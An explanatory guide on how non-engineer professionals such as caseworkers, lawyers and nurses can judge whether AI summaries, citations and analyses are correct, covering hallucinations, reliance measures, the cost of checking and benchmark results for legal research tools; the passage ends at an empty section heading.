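# Making AI tools transparent and checkable for staff who are not engineers

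## What transparency and checkability mean for people who use AI but do not build it

Lawyers, nurses, auditors and caseworkers now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to summarise records, draft documents and answer questions. They know their own professions and are responsible for the results, but they have no part in building or testing the tools. Two properties of a tool matter to them, transparency and checkability. Transparency is how much the tool and its supplier tell users about its purpose, the source of an output and what the tool did to produce it. Checkability is how far a particular user can establish whether an output is right, given their time and knowledge. Staff often can't judge a tool's answers even when its workings are open, as social care illustrates.

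### A caseworker and a summary

Suppose a social worker in an English council takes over a family's case, and an AI tool has condensed many years of notes by several predecessors to a page. Summarising case notes and searching complex case histories are both officially recognised uses of AI, included in the government's first guidance on AI in social care for England, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). Refusing the summary is not obviously safer. Electronic care records often span decades and no practitioner can read all of them, as *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* points out, and people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know what was in the record.

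But AI summaries contain errors, some of them serious. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, consulted 39 social workers in 17 local authorities about tools that transcribe conversations and turn them into notes. One of these social workers, quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, found that the tool's output mentioned suicidal ideation although the client had never mentioned it. The worker caught the error while checking the text before it went into the case notes.

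That worker could easily check the sentence because they had been part of the conversation. The colleague who inherits the file wasn't there, so they can't tell the false sentence from the others on the page. They could refute it only by searching years of notes for something that isn't there. Checkability depends on who is reading and what they already know, so nobody can assess it by inspecting the tool alone.

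The recollections of 39 volunteers are not enough to establish an error rate. The auditor general of Ontario ran a more systematic test, putting simulated conversations between doctors and patients through 20 AI note-taking systems. *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, published by TVN24, reports that 45% of the systems added false information, 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health. These figures count the systems that made each error, so they do not show what share of notes would be wrong. The province's health ministry replied that about 5,000 doctors use such tools and that it knew of no harm to patients, but this is weak reassurance because errors that nobody notices go unreported.

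### What the caseworker needs to know

Before opening any summary, the caseworker needs to know what the tool is for and where it fails. The supplier may have tested it on hour-long conversations but never on a thirty-year file. The tool may tend to drop mental-health details, as most of the Ontario systems did. Staff can learn this once and apply it to every output, but some now know it much better than others. Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace report, in which some social workers had seen misrepresentations that could lead directly to harm, while others were less aware that the tools carried risks.

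Staff can know a tool's general weaknesses and still not know whether a particular sentence is true. If a caseworker reads in the summary that the mother has stopped drinking, they need to know which note the claim came from, who wrote it and when. A remark by the mother in 2019 and a report from a clinic last month would justify very different decisions.

The caseworker may also need to know whether the tool processed the whole file to produce the page. It may have stopped at a length limit, or skipped scanned letters because it could not read handwriting. A summary can be faithful to everything the tool processed and still mislead if the tool skipped an important letter. Citations won't reveal this, since they point only to material the tool used.

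Engineers, by contrast, want the training data, the model's version and settings, its scores on standard tests and a technical log of failed runs, because their job is to find out how the system behaves over thousands of inputs and then change it. The caseworker can't change the tool and has one family to decide about. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes transparency as supporting human understanding, which different people seek for different purposes. It lists four common ways of providing transparency: reports on the model, published test results, explanations of outputs and statements of uncertainty. Reports and test results describe the model in general, so they can help a council decide whether to buy a tool, but they rarely help anyone judge a particular summary.

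*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, distinguishes explanations of why a system produced an output from explanations that help a person assess whether the output is correct. In an example the paper borrows, someone asks an AI system whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and the system answers "yes". To check that answer, the person has to solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can check the answer by following the line, without knowing how the system found it.

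The maze is an example of an opaque system giving a checkable answer. A closed commercial tool that links each sentence of a summary to a dated case note is another, because anyone with access to the file can open the note. A transparent system can also give an answer that its users cannot check. A supplier could publish a model's code, training data and every test result, but if the model rated a family as "moderate risk", the caseworker would still have no way to judge the rating.

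Openness also does not reveal every kind of error to the person reading. Google's Gemma is an open model, which anyone can download and examine. Researchers at the London School of Economics found that it played down women's physical and mental health problems in comparison with men's when it summarised case notes (LSE, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, 2025). A caseworker with one woman's summary has nothing to compare it with, and each sentence in it may be defensible. The bias appears only when someone compares many summaries. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) raises this concern about social workers, who take full responsibility for the output but find a low-level, persistent bias harder to spot than a plain falsehood. For this kind of error, staff do depend on somebody else to test the tool, and on the supplier or the employer to tell them the result.

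### How a language model writes, and why its errors read well

Most of these tools use a language model, a program that writes by predicting what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. It works from the instructions, the case notes and whatever it has already written. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, using patterns it learned in training on very large amounts of text. It then picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the choice usually involves some chance, two runs on the same file can produce different summaries.

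Clear notes make the right words likely, so the summary is accurate. When the notes are thin or ambiguous, a phrase that is common in documents of that type may be more likely than the correct one. The result is a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources, such as an invented court case. The basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the file, though developers can add a step that does.

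An AI tool produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, so they share a style. *AI is being used in social services* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2025) describes a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who drafted documents with ChatGPT. One draft called a doll used for sexual purposes an "age-appropriate toy". The phrase is normal in social-work writing, so a supervisor skimming the report could easily miss the error. Clumsy or hesitant writing sometimes warns readers that a human author is unsure of the facts. Readers look for similar signs in AI output, and Passi and colleagues report that people often take its fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

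In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a collection of documents, such as the council's case files, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. This lets the model use private or recent material that was not in its training data, and gives the user sources to check. The model still writes by prediction, however. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, warn that the answer may not reflect the retrieved sources even when the citations look relevant. The search can also miss important passages.

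### Trust and reliance

Institutions that introduce a tool often survey staff on whether they trust it, but the answers don't reliably show whether staff rely on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows older research on automation in treating trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the tool will help when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. A caseworker with a backlog may distrust the tool and paste in its summary anyway, while a colleague who trusts it may still strike out a sentence that doesn't fit the case.

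People who say they are willing to rely on an AI system do tend to follow its recommendations more often, but the link is loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so participants' survey scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Following advice more often is also not an improvement when the advice is bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a tool when they should.

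Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without the scrutiny one would otherwise apply. Anyone measuring this bias has to separate people who reached the tool's answer on their own from people who gave up a better answer to agree with it.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

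Schemmer and colleagues make that separation by fixing the order of events. The person answers first, then sees the tool's answer, then gives a final answer. Two fractions summarise what happened in the cases where one side was right and the other wrong:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong adopts the tool's correct answer, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the tool right.
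- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps that answer against the tool's wrong one, out of all cases in which the person was right at first and the tool wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be as high as possible. Someone who accepted everything the tool suggested would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who ignored the tool would score the reverse.

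An invented office makes the arithmetic concrete. Its staff decide 100 cases, each with one right answer.

| Staff's first answer | Tool's answer | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Staff gained 15 correct decisions and lost 6, so the number of right answers rose from 75 to 84. A manager who saw only that rise would not know that in 6 cases a member of staff had the right answer and changed it after seeing the tool's advice.

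The tool alone would have scored 85. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when person and tool together do better than either does alone. This office narrowly misses that standard, but this alone is not a good reason for staff to accept every answer the tool gives. Doing so would add 5 corrections but raise the number of new errors from 6 to 10, and where a wrong decision can leave a child in danger, the extra errors might well outweigh the one case gained.

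The office's score depends on which version of the measure is used. Passi and colleagues describe correct reliance on AI as agreement with correct outputs, including those that only confirm what the person already thought. By that definition the office scores 94% (80 out of 85), but in most of those 80 cases the tool made no difference. The stricter measure gives 75%.

Real results vary widely. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who received the tool's verdict without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, so they tended to keep their own answers, whereas the invented staff tended to accept the tool's. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, an error rate no office would accept in a working tool. Dermatologists in a study by Chanda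 and colleagues scored about 64% on both measures.

Reporting both figures also reveals trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were very wide (0.3 to 32.9% for the rise, 1.0 to 24.6% for the fall), so the sizes of these effects are highly uncertain. Still, an explanation that makes people more likely to accept good advice may also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

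The measures leave out the 5 cases in which staff and the tool made the same mistake. Those mistakes are probably the hardest to catch because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, people can scrutinize an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants rather than people like the caseworker.

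Summaries also fit the scheme badly. A summary can be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth, and the caseworker has usually not formed an answer before reading it. To get the two figures for a summarising tool, an institution would have to choose specific questions about a sample of files, such as whether the client has ever reported suicidal thoughts, and have staff answer them from the notes before they see the summary.

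## Deciding which work to give the tool

The same tool can be safe for one task and dangerous for another. A caseworker can check a copied date of birth by glancing at the form, but can't check a risk rating that way. Institutions should approve the tool for each task separately, because general approval leaves each member of staff to discover these differences alone.

### Four questions about each task

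Whoever sets up the tool can list the tasks that staff want to hand over and ask four questions about each:

1. What does a right answer look like?
2. Who on the staff could recognise a wrong one, using material they actually have?
3. How long would that take them?
4. What does a missed error cost, and can anyone undo it?

The first question is easy to answer for a copied date but hard for a summary, because staff have to agree on which omissions count as errors. If experienced colleagues would disagree about what the correct output is, nobody can count the tool's mistakes, and the other three questions have no firm answers either.

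The answer to the second question should be someone who knows enough to spot a mistake, which may not be the person who signs the document. Even specialists can miss errors in text that reads well. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of a small, specialised group of evaluators at one institution, found that fluent wording and citations could hide factual errors from them.

The answer to the third question is the time and skill needed to check whether one output is right. Answers to the fourth vary widely, from a wrong phone number, which leads to one more call, to a wrongly refused benefit, which can leave a family without its home before an appeal succeeds.

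Good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on another. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), Ahuja, an independent researcher, tested four language models on six document tasks from financial services. The models made no errors when extracting fixed fields from fund documents, but averaged 88.9% accuracy when classifying clients under a regulation and 79.9% when reconciling a balance with a list of transactions. One model scored 92.7% across all the tasks but 31.9% on reconciliation. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so accuracy on real documents may well be lower.

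A successful demonstration is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, and 57 got everything right in one run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which included accuracy across all cases and consistent answers to repeated requests.

### The break-even calculation

*Caveat Lector* (2024), an early assessment of language models in legal practice, advised lawyers to weigh the effort of verifying a text against the effort of writing it. Once errors come into the comparison, it becomes a short calculation. Using the tool pays if

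time saved per item > L × [e(1 − d) − h]

where e is the tool's error rate, d is the detection rate (the share of the tool's errors that the people checking it catch), h is the error rate when staff do the work by hand, and L is the cost of a missed error, measured in time. The term e(1 − d) is the share of items that go out with an uncaught error. Subtracting h leaves the extra errors per item that come from using the tool, and multiplying by L turns them into time.

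Suppose a letter takes 30 minutes to write by hand, or 2 minutes to generate and 10 to check, so the tool saves 18 minutes. The tool makes an error in 5% of letters, and staff make an error in 0.5% of the letters they write by hand. If checkers catch 80% of the tool's errors, 1% of letters go out wrong, which is 5 more per 1,000 than before. The tool then saves time overall if each extra wrong letter takes less than 60 hours to put right (18 minutes ÷ 0.005). If checkers catch only 30% of the errors, that limit falls to 10 hours.

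| Checking time | Detection rate | Time saved per letter | Extra errors per 1,000 letters | Using the tool pays if a missed error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80% | 18 minutes | 5 | 60 hours |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 18 minutes | 30 | 10 hours |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 3 minutes | 5 | 10 hours |
| 25 minutes | 30% | 3 minutes | 30 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

When checking takes 25 minutes, the time saved on 1,000 letters shrinks from 300 hours to 50. Five extra errors that each take 10 hours to deal with would use up all of it. Staff also have to fix the errors they catch. If they rewrite 4% of the letters from scratch, that adds an average of 1.2 minutes per letter, which is about 7% of an 18-minute saving but 40% of a 3-minute saving.

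A longer check should catch more errors. If staff catch 90% of the tool's errors in this example, the checked letters contain as many errors as letters written by hand. The tool is then worth using however serious an error is, though it saves only 3 minutes a letter. Above 90%, the checked letters are more accurate than those written by hand. The general threshold is 1 − h/e, so the better staff already are at the work, the larger the share of the tool's errors they have to catch.

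*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, derives the same rule and applies it to published experiments. In one of them, consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were right. Those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so using the model saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants' managers would have seen the faster work but not the extra errors. These error rates aren't typical, because GPT-4 is an old model and the problem was chosen to be hard for it.

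Checking time also limits how much time a better model can save. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare the results with human work. According to Lijo's account of the figures, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft that GPT-5 produced in under 5. An expert who reviews every draft can therefore work at most about 3.6 times faster, even if every draft is perfect. If the expert starts again whenever the draft isn't better than their own work would have been, they work only 1.12 times faster. GPT-5 is no longer current, but even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7 times.

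### How long to check

The detection rate depends partly on how long people look. Lijo uses a model from search theory in which each extra minute finds the same fraction of the remaining errors. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes of checking catches 86% of errors and 25 minutes catches 99%. Checking stops being worthwhile when another minute of it is expected to save less than a minute of later work. If repairing an error takes 10 minutes and dealing with a missed one takes 10 hours, this happens when the chance that an error remains falls below about 0.85%.

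With a more accurate tool, staff who check sensibly therefore reach the stopping point sooner, but about 0.85% of the finished items still contain an error. The finished work improves only when the tool's own error rate falls below 0.85%, and staff should then stop checking altogether. But first someone has to show that the tool is that accurate. On Lijo's figures, doing so with 95% confidence would take 352 audited drafts in a row without an error.

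The model assumes that a checker with enough time would find any error, which is often false. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that flags mistakes in American food-benefit cases for staff to review. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, raising the share of detectable errors that the system flagged from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions meeting their error target only from 17 to 21. The system could not detect some types of error at all. Similarly, people checking an AI tool cannot find a mistake when the evidence of it is not in the file.

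### What the calculation leaves out

L counts only staff time, but much of the harm from a missed error falls on other people. If a family loses a benefit for two months, the office may spend three hours on the appeal, while the family goes without food or falls behind on rent. An institution can add an allowance for such harm, but it must then decide how many staff hours someone else's loss is worth, and no number is sensible for a child's injury. For tasks like these, the institution can use the calculation to reject the tool but not to approve it.

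The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally serious. The tool's errors may be worse than the ones staff make, and they may repeatedly affect the same group. For example, the London School of Economics researchers found that summaries of case notes understated women's health needs.

Most institutions do not know e or d. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who has no evidence about where her tool tends to fail on a particular task, so she must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool, but it leaves them to gather that evidence themselves. An institution can measure both rates by testing the tool and its checkers on cases with known answers. Until then, the safest course is to run the calculation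 with a low detection rate, such as 30%, and see whether using the tool is still worthwhile.

### When staff are asked to check work they could not do

It is realistic to assume that staff will catch few errors when the tool does something outside their own skills, such as statistical analysis. Virk and Liu (2025) tested this in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* with marketing and sales professionals who used marketing data at work but had no professional experience in programming or data science. A language model, Llama 3.1, wrote and ran code to answer eight business questions about 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. It then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants did not see the code, but the researchers corrected any explanations that did not match it.

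Ten people took part in the first survey. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate its methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings. They received $8, with a further $6 for the three who performed best. These conditions gave them more reason to look for errors than most office workers usually have.

The ten participants didn't catch any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and all ten missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu classed as safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision. Lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain this. One analysis of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, which anyone in marketing knows about, and most participants missed the omission. Another search for the best level of spending covered only the range the company had already tried,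 and nobody objected. Participants were better at criticising what the explanation contained than at noticing what it left out, and some criticised steps that were sound.

Virk and Liu then tried two changes on 18 new participants. They divided the explanations into clearly marked steps, and for half the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. The clear steps substantially improved detection of only one flaw, a simple one in which the AI was asked about prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this with clear steps alone, compared with five of ten in the first survey and four of nine when the alternatives were also listed. With the alternatives, participants found more flaws on four of the eight tasks but fewer on three, possibly because the alternatives were technical and distracting.

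These samples are too small to settle what formatting does. A difference as large as that between eight of nine and five of ten would arise by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test), and the two surveys used different AI responses. People might also catch more mistakes in their own company's data. The broader finding is harder to dismiss, because motivated people who had been told to expect mistakes still missed obvious ones.

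Llama 3.1 is also well behind current models, which make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are still awkward for staff to check. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tested agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as search or code. The agents typically selected the right data but planned the calculation wrongly or made mistakes in carrying it out. Those are errors of method, and Virk and Liu's participants often discussed methods only in broad terms.

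Automatic warnings are of limited help. In the user study in *MUSE* (2026), the most common mistake by data-analysis agents, at 56%, was an unverified assumption about how the data were organised. Users tended to act on warnings with an obvious fix and more often left alone those that required subject knowledge, where a professional ought to have the advantage. Staff also cannot leave all the checking to another model. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) found that current models detect some problems within a single field of a dataset but are unreliable on problems that lie between fields or require outside information. These papers mostly concern the tools' mistakes, so Virk and Liu remain the more direct evidence on whether business staff catch them.

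Asking staff whether they can check the output is not a reliable way to find out. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts by researchers who program, a more technical group than Virk and Liu's. Over half said they ran the code to see whether it worked, which can reveal a crash but not a wrong method. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a colleague's review. Their confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported, and the less experienced programmers rated the tool above themselves.

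### How accurate a tool must be for less experienced staff

If novices catch fewer errors, they need a more accurate tool. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) tries to quantify this with a simulation. A clinical error happens in the model when the tool is wrong and the nurse follows it, so the error rate is (1 − accuracy) × reliance. This is the same as e(1 − d), with reliance as the share of errors that nobody catches. In the model, reliance rises with the tool's accuracy and the complexity of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience.

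| Nurse and task | Accuracy needed for under 10% errors | Accuracy needed for under 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, complex task | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Ten years, complex task | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| Ten years, simple task | 80.6% | 53.9% |

No nurses took part in this work. Tajima estimated how reliance changes with accuracy from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted the outcomes of speed dates. The effects of experience and complexity are assumptions, so the result that novices need a more accurate tool was built into the model. The highest figure is also nearly true by definition, because someone who always followed the tool would need it to be 90% accurate to stay under 10% errors, and the simulated novices followed it about 94% of the time. Tajima's estimate that language models are 50 to 70% accurate on complex clinical tasks rests on studies published in 2024,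 so it may not apply to current models.

The variations on the model are more informative. When Tajima halved the rate at which novices followed wrong advice on complex tasks, the accuracy the tool needed to keep errors under 20% fell from 77.9% to 51.6%. A hospital therefore learns little from a tool's accuracy alone. It would also have to measure how often its own new and experienced nurses catch the tool's mistakes. Another variation included the errors nurses make when they override the tool. In that version, if experienced nurses are right only 70% of the time on their own, no tool can bring their errors on simple tasks below 10%, because they sometimes reject correct advice.

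### When nobody can check

An institution that cannot name anyone able to recognise a wrong answer has four options.

An organization can narrow the task until staff can check the result. For example, a caseworker can ask for every note that mentions an injury, with its date, instead of a risk rating, and then read the notes. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a public defender's office that explored text-generating models and found that they missed legal nuances and gave incomplete or irrelevant answers. Such models could also invent citations, and the paper calls these failures unacceptable where a client's case is at stake. It contrasts the models with retrieval. A search tool that only returns existing documents cannot invent a case, but it can miss one, so it suits work where staff would notice a gap or can tolerate it.

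The second option is to bring in a specialist, such as a statistician for a sales forecast. The specialist's time counts as checking time and may cancel out the gain from using the tool. If the same analysis recurs every month, each run needs less of that time, because the specialist can approve the method once and staff can then check only that the right data went in.

For work that follows fixed rules, the institution can use a deterministic tool, which always gives the same output for the same input. Examples are a benefits calculator and a tested spreadsheet. If such a tool is wrong, it will be wrong in every similar case, but a specialist can find the fault once and correct it for everyone. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that, in law, a language model should draft an argument and a deterministic program should block anything that fails verification. This requires lawyers to express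 the relevant law in a formal language, and the program would not catch a mistake in that translation. The approach looks more promising for eligibility rules with dates and income limits than for judgements about what is reasonable.

The last option is to refuse to use the tool for the work. An institution should do so when nobody could recognise a wrong answer before someone acts on it, the resulting harm would be serious or irreversible, and the other three options don't fit. It should also refuse if using the tool seems worthwhile only when harm to people outside the office is ignored. If checking the output properly takes as long as doing the work by hand, the tool saves no time and is worth using only if tests show that it reduces errors.

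A decision not to use AI for a task should name the task rather than the tool, and record what evidence would change the decision. It also has to include another way for staff to do the work, because those who still have a forecast to deliver may well use AI despite a ban. Of the 26 marketing and sales professionals whom Virk and Liu asked, 18 already used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly.

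## Showing where each statement came from

A caseworker who doubts the sentence "the mother has stopped drinking" may spend longer looking for the note behind it than reading the note. If the tool shows the note beside the sentence, the caseworker only has to read it. Source links are therefore the most direct way to reduce the work of checking, but they are useful only if the source supports the sentence and somebody reads it. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which even random citations raised people's trust in AI answers.

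### How a tool attaches its sources

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages, often a paragraph or more long, and stores them in a searchable index. A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation with citations then fetches passages from the index, writes an answer and links the answer to the passages.

A search program compares the question with the index and returns the closest matching passages. Simple versions look for shared words. Others compare numerical representations of meaning, so that a search for "alcohol" also finds "drinking". CORA, the dermatology assistant that Chanda and colleagues built, fetches 50 candidate passages, and a language model checks whether they contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, the model rewrites the search and repeats it, for up to three rounds. Even so, it rated the evidence sufficient for only 45.5%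 of 4,855 test questions.

The tool then gives the question and the best passages (ten in CORA's case) to the model that writes the answer. It also tells the model to use only those passages, though the model may not follow this instruction.

Some tools create the links while the model writes. CORA numbers each passage and instructs the model to list the numbers of the passages it used. An ordinary program can then turn such numbers into links. But the model predicts the numbers just as it predicts words, so they are not a record of what shaped the answer.

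Other tools write the answer first, then use a second program to find the passage most like each sentence and link to it. The passage may share the sentence's subject and vocabulary without supporting it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) suspected that Westlaw's tool added its links this way when they tested legal research tools for *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study. The tool sometimes relied on overruled cases without citing them, perhaps because a later step withheld links to cases that carried a warning flag. Readers then had no link for the statements most likely to be false.

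### Five ways a citation can fail

The crudest failure is citing a source that does not exist, such as the invented cases for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. It mostly happens when a model writes references without looking anything up. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) had several models draft legal documents and checked over 8,000 case citations against two legal databases. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Neither model is current, but the result suggests that upgrading to a newer model may not fix the problem. Fetching real documents makes this failure much rarer but does not eliminate it. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool referred to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

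More often the source is real but doesn't support the statement. The same tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for a rule about loan collateral, although the court had held the opposite. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had found that both the Westlaw and Lexis tools gave answers that sounded reasonable but often cited cases that did not establish the principle. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

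An answer can also drop a qualification that its source includes. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI answered that a person under a domestic-violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, one of the American federal appeal regions. The article it cited described a federal ban but also explained that the Fifth Circuit's own court had held the ban unconstitutional. People make this mistake too. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980 which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. Later authors often cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that it covered only hospital patients. An answer drawn from a case file could make the same mistake by leaving out just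 the words "mother reports".

An out-of-date source is harder to notice because the passage may match the statement. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as still valid and cited the decision that had overturned it. A risk assessment from 2019 can mislead a caseworker in the same way if a later one has replaced it. The caseworker could tell only from the date or from a note that something newer exists.

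The last kind of failure occurs when the tool never fetches the decisive document. The answer can then be wrong even if every citation is accurate. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar.

Research agents, which run many searches before they write, also miss a lot. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found about 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and newer agents found at most 25% in a re-test. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reference lists are not a reliable standard of what belongs, so some of those omissions may be harmless. But a caseworker can't assume that a missing note of an injury is harmless.

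Tools make mistakes for different reasons. In the Stanford test, poor fetching of documents contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's faulty answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's most common cause, at 61%, was faulty reasoning about documents that often seemed relevant. Someone who opens the cited case has a fair chance of catching faulty reasoning, but they have to do their own search to catch poor fetching.

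### Citation precision and coverage

Two measures describe how well a tool cites its sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Coverage, which technical papers often call citation recall, is the share of statements supported by at least one of their citations.

Suppose a summary makes ten factual statements. Eight have one citation each, two have none, and six of the eight citations support their statements. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Coverage is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

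An institution should ask for both figures, because a supplier can raise either one in a way that leaves the reader worse off. If the tool deletes the two bad citations, precision rises to 100%, but four statements have no source. If it attaches three citations to every statement, and nine of the ten statements get one good citation, coverage rises to 90%. But precision falls to 30% (9 out of 30), and the caseworker has to open up to 30 notes to find the nine good ones.

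It should also ask what counted as support. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a language model does the scoring. For coverage, a factual claim without a citation scores zero, which is sensible, and introductory phrases don't need a citation. For precision, however, a passage only has to support "some key points" of the statement, so the article on the gun ban might well pass.

Published scores for citation quality vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Physicians who rated CORA's citations found only 60.6% of them supportive, although 80.2% of its answers had at least one supportive citation. The scores come from different questions, tools and judges, so they do not show that CORA is worse. They also do not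 account for documents that the tool never fetched.

### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research has had more independent testing of this kind than most office work. Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4 between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support it.

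Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool to about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI to about 19%. A third of Westlaw's answers contained a hallucination, as did more than a sixth of the answers from each of the other two. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no documents to search. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average, which left more room for errors and made them slower to check. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard, so these figures do not show how often the tools make errors in ordinary legal work.

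The Stanford test results are also dated. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the test predates LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel.

The main later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which collected answers to 200 questions in July 2025 from three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and from ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The specialist tools scored 78 to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the specialist tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT. The AI products scored 74 to 78% overall, a measure that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, and a group of lawyers working without AI scored 69%.

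The tools have probably improved, but Lexis's 65% in 2024 and the 80% of 2025 can't establish that, because the products, questions and scoring all differed. Vals AI also told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which made fetching easier. Suppliers could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders are missing, so neither test covers legal research with CoCounsel or Protégé. In April 2026 an appeal court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*.

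In the Vals results, ChatGPT failed to find the right documents for eight questions. In such cases it would report the failure but still answer from what it had learned in training. Those answers can be useful, and they earned partial credit, but they have no source for the reader to check.

### The CSIRO experiment

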